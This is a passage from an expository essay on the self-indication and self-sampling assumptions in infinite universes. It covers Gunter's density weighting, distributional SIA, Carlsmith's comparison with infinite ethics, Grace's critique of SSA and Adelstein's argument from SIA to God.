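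The physicist Sean Carroll had objected to this kind of reasoning with two theories that differ only about whether a planet of the star Tau Ceti is empty or home to 10 trillion intelligent lizards. If you should expect to be a typical observer, not being a lizard seems to count against the lizard theory before anyone has looked. Dorr and Arntzenius accepted this conclusion if nobody lives anywhere except on Earth and at Tau Ceti. They compared the lizard theory with one on which most humanlike creatures have DNA with more than two kinds of base pair. Discovering that ours has only two would surely count against that theory, and they saw no reason to treat facts differently because we have always known them.

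The blog post *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* agrees with Carroll. It argues that we identify Tau Ceti by its position relative to us, so a theory that puts lizards there already places them somewhere other than where we are, and doesn't imply that we were likely to be lizards. This is a good answer about a named star, but it doesn't help with a theory on which lizards are ten thousand times more common than humans across the universe. Theories in cosmology are usually general in this way.

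### Weights and densities

Gunter defended SIA instead, and started from a formula that covers both SIA and SSA. Each possible observer in your situation gets a weight, which you multiply by the prior probability of the universe that contains that observer. The probability of a hypothesis is then

(total for observers in your situation in universes where the hypothesis is true) / (total for all observers in your situation).

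If every weight is 1, the formula gives SIA. If each weight is 1 divided by the number of reference-class observers in that universe, it gives SSA. You can choose weights between these extremes, for example to count an insect as an observer to a small degree. The certainty result comes from giving infinitely many observers a weight of 1 each.

Gunter preferred SIA partly because observers who use SSA can fail to learn from experience if their reference class is too narrow. Suppose that a universe hospitable to life contains 1,000 people with exactly your experiences, plus one brain that formed by chance and shares them, while a lifeless universe contains only one such brain. Under SIA, your experiences favour the hospitable universe by 1,001 to 1. Under SSA, if your reference class includes only observers who share your experiences, every member has them in both universes, so you learn nothing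 from them. This objection doesn't apply to Dorr and Arntzenius, because their reference class includes observers with very different experiences.

For infinite universes, Gunter suggested replacing the number of observers in your situation with their density, as Ćirković had done within our horizon. You find the density inside a ball around any point and let the ball grow. An infinite universe then has no advantage over a finite one with the same density, so the certainty result disappears. You can also compare many infinite universes with each other. If every galaxy contains observers in your situation on one theory and one galaxy in a million does on another, this method favours the first theory by a million to one. In the coin toss on infinitely many planets, tails has a probability of 99% before you see your room number, the same as under SIA for a single planet.

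Gunter thought that the change would make no difference in finite universes, but this is true only if they are all the same size. The change also requires assuming that no infinite universe is larger than another. If two growing universes have the same density and the second is always twice as large as the first, SIA favours the second by two to one at every stage. But if both grow forever, the density rule treats the resulting infinite universes as equal. Gunter accepted that this means giving up the intuition that the second would still be twice as large.

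The density can also depend on the shape of the growing region. Suppose that observers fill four 10-degree wedges that point north, south, east and west from a centre. The wedges take up 11% of any circle around that centre. They take up about 9% of a square around it if the sides face the compass points, and 16% if the corners do. Gunter preferred circles because nothing in the physics singles out a direction for the squares, and because the average over all orientations of the square is also 11%.

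Such arguments don't help if the density never approaches a limit. Gunter gave the example of a universe made of rings, alternately full and empty, each with the same area as everything inside it. Every full ring moves the density halfway towards 1, and every empty ring halves it. As you move outwards, the density ends up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Gunter thought our universe was very unlikely to be structured this way.

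Choosing a unit of volume that works across different universes is harder. If everything in a second universe, including its atoms, is half as wide as in ours, the density of observers there is eight times higher. It would be odd to conclude that you are eight times more likely to live there, because the people in it would notice no difference. Universes with different numbers of dimensions are even harder to compare, since a region of a flat two-dimensional universe has no volume in a three-dimensional one. Gunter suggested measuring the size of a region by the information it contains, which does not depend on the number of dimensions.

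### Distributional SIA

A variant called distributional SIA doesn't need volumes. You sort the possible observers in each universe into types and assign a probability to being each type. You then multiply the prior of that universe by

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the types. If there are n equally likely types, the sum is n × 1/n², or 1/n, so the multiplier is n, as in ordinary SIA.

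The multiplier is finite even if there are infinitely many types. Suppose an infinite universe has types with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The squares of these probabilities add up to 1/3, so you multiply the universe's prior by 3. A finite universe with ten equally likely types gets a multiplier of 10, so it gains more than the infinite one. The certainty result therefore no longer follows. But if universes can have any finite number of equally likely types, the total weight can still be infinite, as it was under ordinary SIA with priors proportional to 1/n².

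Distributional SIA can also compare infinite universes. In the coin toss on infinitely many planets, if the types are the room numbers, the multiplier is 10 for heads and 1,000 for tails. This again gives tails a probability of 99%.

This works because you can easily match the rooms on one planet with those on another. Other cases have no such obvious choice of types. If an infinite universe repeats the same finite region forever, you could put all the copies of a person into one type, and the repetition would add nothing. You could also treat the copies as different types, but then you have to decide how likely you are to be each one. The multiplier depends on that decision, and you couldn't learn from observation which choice is right, because the copies all see the same things.

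When the types are not equally likely, the result also depends on when you apply the rule. Suppose that one universe has three types, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and another has only one. The two universes have equal priors, and you then learn something that rules out the first of the three types and nothing else. The odds in favour of the first universe are then 4 to 3 if you applied the rule before learning this, and 2 to 1 if you apply it afterwards. Ordinary SIA gives 2 to 1 either way, because two types remain in the first universe and one in the second.

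## From 2021: Carlsmith's defence and the parallel with infinite ethics

Gunter and others changed SIA to make it work in infinite universes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, kept SIA unchanged and argued that it is better than SSA despite its problems with infinity. He gave a more cautious version of the argument in his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022).

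Carlsmith rejects SSA partly because of a case in which a boulder is rolling towards a puppy you can't reach. Nobody else exists, but you have a button that creates a trillion people, and you firmly decide to press it unless the boulder swerves. If the boulder hits the puppy, you will be one of about a trillion people, and under SSA you were very unlikely to be the one at the button. You should therefore expect the boulder to swerve, unless you already thought the odds against its swerving were about a trillion to one. SIA doesn't imply this, because there is one person at the button whether or not the boulder swerves.

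Many philosophers reject SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Carlsmith thought we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion, and compared it with the repugnant conclusion in ethics, which is that enough people with lives barely worth living are better than any given number of people with excellent lives. The repugnant conclusion follows from totalism, the view that the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare. Philosophers have tried hard to avoid it, but the alternatives also have strange results. Carlsmith noted in the thesis that both conclusions come from adding up many small contributions. Each extra person adds a little welfare under totalism and a little probability under SIA.

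### God's button

Carlsmith was less comfortable with infinite sums. He conceded that SIA seems to rule out too confidently a finite universe, which scientists still take seriously. If the universe were finite, everyone in it who relied on SIA would be certain of something false. He also conceded that SIA provides no way to reason about which infinite universe you are in. He credited the researcher Paul Christiano with pairing the two problems, which the thesis calls a "double whammy".

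In Carlsmith's example, God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you. God tosses a fair coin and presses the button once on heads and twice on tails. If each press created a million copies, there would be twice as many on tails, and SIA would give tails a probability of 2/3. But one press creates infinitely many copies, and a second press doesn't make that number larger. Carlsmith guessed that SIA might then give tails a probability of 1/2. He disliked this answer because the real universe may be infinite, and he still wanted to answer 1/3 in cases like Sleeping Beauty.

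Under Gunter's density rule, the answer depends on where God puts the copies. If the second batch fills gaps in the first, the density doubles and the probability of tails is 2/3. If God spreads everyone out to make room, the density stays the same and the probability of tails is 1/2.

The thesis adds a case in which SSA fails too. On heads, God creates an endless line of people in blue jackets, except that every millionth person has a red one. On tails, everyone has a red jacket. You wake up in a red jacket. If the line were long but finite, SIA and SSA would both make tails a million times more likely than heads. With an endless line, SIA has to compare two infinite numbers of people in red, and SSA has to divide an infinite number of people in red by an infinite total. Neither rule gives an answer unless you add something like Gunter's densities or the growing spheres of Dorr and Arntzenius.

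### Doubting SIA

Carlsmith's simplest reply is the familiar one that you should keep some doubt about SIA. If you give SIA a 50% chance of being right, and give the other 50% to a rule that puts the probability of an infinite universe at 1%, your overall probability for an infinite universe is 50.5%.

This lets you learn from astronomy again, but evidence for a finite universe now counts against SIA. If you treat SIA as a hypothesis that predicts an infinite universe and give it a probability of 50%, a measurement that favours a finite universe by a million to one lowers that probability to about one in a million. Carlsmith accepted that SIA is vulnerable in this way. He wrote that if the universe turned out to be definitely finite, there would be a strong temptation to throw SIA out, unless someone had revised it to remove the certainty that the universe is infinite.

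He then asked whether we already have evidence of this kind. If SIA favours worlds with more observers like you, you might expect to bump into copies of yourself when you cross a room. He answered that SIA favours only observers in your epistemic situation, which includes an apparently empty room, so copies who could see each other wouldn't count. This answer seems right, but it doesn't help if the evidence shows that the whole universe is finite.

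### The opposite fault in SSA

Katja Grace (2011), in *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher*, argued that people who use SSA also become certain, but that the world is finite. If you know that space is finite and how old the universe is, you know that only finitely many observers have lived so far. As in the doomsday argument, your chance of being one of these early observers shrinks as the total grows, and it is zero if observers continue forever. Under SSA you must therefore be certain that they won't. Under SIA you can remain unsure, because the number of observers alive at this date is the same however long the universe lasts. Grace concluded that a philosopher who uses SSA is as presumptuous as one who uses SIA.

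Carlsmith agreed that SSA has this fault but thought it might be slightly less serious than SIA's, since in many infinite worlds it is hard to know where you are. If endless space contains endless copies of Earth, for example, knowing that you are on Earth doesn't place you in any finite group, and SSA doesn't rule that universe out. SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite without any information about your location. Grace's argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects SIA for its certainty and then adopts SSA, but it gives no reason to accept either rule.

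### From one third to certainty

Carlsmith also argued that if you answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, you will find it hard to avoid certainty about infinity. If Beauty wakes once on heads and n times on tails, the same reasoning gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 1). That is 1/3 for two wakings and 1/1,001 for a thousand. Now suppose tails leads to infinitely many wakings. These include a first thousand, a first million and so on, so you should surely be at least as confident of tails as you would be with any finite number. The probability of heads must then be below 1/(n + 1) for every n, so it must be zero.

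You could block this step by giving less and less weight to each additional waking. Carlsmith noted that a theory called UDASSA does this by weighting observers according to how easily a computer program could pick them out. The weights can have a finite sum even if there are infinitely many observers. But they depend on an arbitrary choice of computer, and they differ even between wakings that feel exactly the same. Carlsmith also found it implausible that extra wakings should matter less and less.

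Matthew Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argued that people who answer 1/2 have a worse problem. In his version, there will be a poker game at the end of the first day. If it produces ten royal flushes in a row, Beauty never wakes again, and otherwise she wakes infinitely many times. By their reasoning, she should think the flushes extremely unlikely when she wakes. She then learns that it is the first day. If there are infinitely many wakings, the chance that this is the first is zero, so she must be certain that ten royal flushes are coming.

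SIA gives a sensible answer if Beauty applies it after learning the day, since there is one first-day waking either way. But if she applies it as soon as she wakes, she gives the flushes a probability of zero. She then learns something that had probability zero on the only hypothesis she has left, and she can't use ordinary Bayesian reasoning to work out what to believe next. With a finite number of wakings, the order makes no difference. Adelstein's case therefore counts against answering 1/2, but it also creates a difficulty for SIA.

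### The hat of possible people

To make the certainty seem less strange, Carlsmith imagined God drawing people out of a hat. The hat contains everyone who could be in your epistemic situation, which is infinitely many people. If God drew only finitely many of them, you had no chance of being drawn. You were drawn, so he must have drawn infinitely many. The few people drawn in a finite universe would be wrong about this, but you could be sure that you weren't one of them.

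In the thesis, Carlsmith said he didn't find this or his other replies especially comforting. The picture seems to give you zero chance of existing, and he doubted that infinitely many draws would easily fix this. If the hat held as many people as there are points on a line, for example, God could draw one after another forever and still be almost certain to miss you.

Jesse Clifton questioned the picture itself in a comment under Carlsmith's post. If you draw a ball from an urn that is equally likely to contain ten balls or 100, you wouldn't conclude that it probably contains 100 just because there would be more balls to draw from. You were going to draw one ball either way. Clifton saw no clear reason to think about existence differently. Bostrom and Olum had already disagreed about whether coming into existence is like a random draw, and Carlsmith's picture assumes that Olum was right.

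### The parallel with infinite ethics

Carlsmith took some comfort from the fact that other respected theories also fail in infinite cases. Under expected utility theory, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest sum. A one-in-a-billion chance of infinite value and a 50% chance of it both make the sum infinite, so the theory gives you no reason to prefer the second. Under totalism, a world with infinitely many good lives has infinite value, and so does a world with twice as many in every region, so totalism can't rank the second world higher. People still use both theories, and Carlsmith thought SIA might be useful in the same way.

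The comparison problems under SIA and totalism have the same source. Both views add up something over people, and you can't compare the totals if they are infinite. Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinitely many people or infinite amounts of value. Bostrom, who has also written on the subject, worried that it could lead to paralysis. If the world already contains infinite value, saving or taking a life doesn't change the total. A totalist would then have no reason to prefer any act with finite effects to any other. If there is also infinite suffering, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

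You can have this worry without SIA. Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that the cosmological theories most favoured at the time implied an infinite world. But without SIA, an infinite world is only one possibility, and astronomers might find evidence against it, whereas under SIA it is the only world you should expect to be in. SIA also implies that infinitely many people have had lives that seemed to them just like yours. If your life has been good so far, and theirs have really been as they seem, these lives alone contain an infinite amount of good.

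Carlsmith considered this paralysis a minor problem compared with others in infinite ethics. You can avoid it in simple cases by counting an outcome as better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Saving a life then improves the world even if the total stays the same. But this principle conflicts with impartiality, the idea that it doesn't matter which people have the good lives.

Suppose there is one person for every integer. In the first world, everyone with a positive number has a good life, and everyone else has a life of zero value. The second world is the same except that person 0 also has a good life. By the first principle, the second world is better. But you can also turn the first world into the second by giving each person the life of the next person up, so that person 0 gets person 1's life, person 1 gets person 2's, and so on. This only changes who has which life,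 so if you are impartial, the two worlds are equally good. Dorr and Arntzenius had used similar rearrangements to show that you can't treat all orders of infinitely many observers alike.

Carlsmith concluded from such conflicts that simple utilitarianism cannot answer every question. Choosing between gambles on infinite outcomes is even harder, and harder still if some infinities are larger than others. The conflicts also affect arguments for giving priority to the distant future. These usually rest on the huge but finite number of people who might live then, and any chance of affecting infinitely many people would outweigh that number.

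### Does the parallel excuse SIA?

The parallel is closest for totalists who maximise expected value. For them, any nonzero chance of infinite value outweighs every finite consideration, just as any nonzero prior for an infinite universe becomes certainty under SIA. In both cases, you then can't choose between the infinite possibilities that remain.

But totalism is a claim about what is good, and it doesn't imply that the universe is infinite. If physicists proved that the universe was finite and that nobody could ever produce infinite value, totalists could add up welfare without the problems that infinite worlds raise. SIA, however, makes its users certain in advance that the universe is infinite, so the same proof would show that they had been wrong.

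SIA is also less useful than the parallel suggests. It gives clear answers to invented problems with a few rooms or wakings, but people also want to apply it to the real universe. Grace, for example, applied it to the question of why we see no sign of aliens. Perhaps life rarely reaches our stage, or perhaps civilisations usually reach it and then die out or stop developing. The second explanation implies more civilisations like ours, so SIA favours it, which is bad news for our future. But in an infinite universe, both explanations can imply infinitely many civilisations at our stage, and SIA then favours neither. Carlsmith admitted this left him unsure what to conclude from SIA about the real world.

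### Adelstein's argument for God

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, accepts the certainty result and extends it to infinities of different sizes. You could number the planets in an endless universe 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out, but no such list can include every point on a line, so there are more points than planets. The people in an ordinary infinite universe could also be listed, which makes their number the smallest kind of infinity. Adelstein thinks SIA infinitely strongly favours a hypothesis that implies a larger infinity of people who might be you. He concludes that you should be certain that there are as many people as there could possibly be, and he puts that number far above the number of points on a line.

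In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein argues that SIA gives you strong reason to think every possible person exists, and names three views that might explain this. One is that a good God would create everyone. The others are Lewis's view that every possible world is real and the physicist Max Tegmark's view that every mathematical structure physically exists. On his blog, Adelstein argues for God. He thinks the other two views would undermine induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, because they imply at least as many worlds where the laws of nature are about to break down as worlds where the laws will continue to hold.

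The larger infinities solve only part of the comparison problem. They let you rank two populations if one is a larger infinity than the other, but two presses of God's button create an infinity of the same size as one press. There may also be no largest infinity for SIA to favour, since mathematicians can construct a larger one from any infinity. Adelstein allows that there might be too many people to form a set. But standard probability theory is about sets, so it is unclear how you would apply SIA to such a population.

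In the blog post *Breaking The Fourth Wall*, Adelstein reports an objection from the physicist Aron Wall, a Christian who doesn't accept this argument for God. Wall finds SIA attractive in finite cases. But if God creates a vast infinity of people, induction might fail for as many of them as it works for, and SIA then gives you no reason to trust induction. Adelstein replied that infinity causes trouble for every theory. Wall answered that it is one thing to say that a theory produces paradoxes when X = 3, and "quite another to say that and then set X=3".

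Adelstein answers that anyone who thinks an infinite population is even possible needs some way to reason about it. That is true, but someone who gives an infinite universe a 50% chance can still reason normally about the possibility that the universe is finite, while SIA gives that possibility zero probability.

He also criticises Wall's approach, which makes you less and less likely to be in each later room of an infinite row. On this approach, there must be some number N such that everyone should bet on being in one of the first N rooms. If everyone did, N people would win and infinitely many would lose. This is a serious objection to Wall's approach, but it doesn't show how SIA could do better.

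Adelstein defends induction by suggesting that God would want the people he loves to have mostly true beliefs. This assumes that God exists, which is the conclusion SIA was supposed to support. An atheist could equally suppose that the best possible collection of worlds exists without a creator, and trust induction for the same reason.

Adelstein hopes that mathematicians will find a better way to compare infinities, perhaps one based on density, by which there are more odd numbers than primes although both sets are infinite. A reader argues in a comment under the post that a century of work on probability gives little reason for this hope. Even when the whole numbers are in their usual order, some sets of them have no density. About 11% of the numbers up to 999 begin with the digit 1, but about 56% of those up to 1,999 do, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these values as you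 count higher. The reader also imagines God telling you only that he has made infinitely many copies of you for whom some claim is true and infinitely many for whom it is false. You would then have no natural order to count them in.
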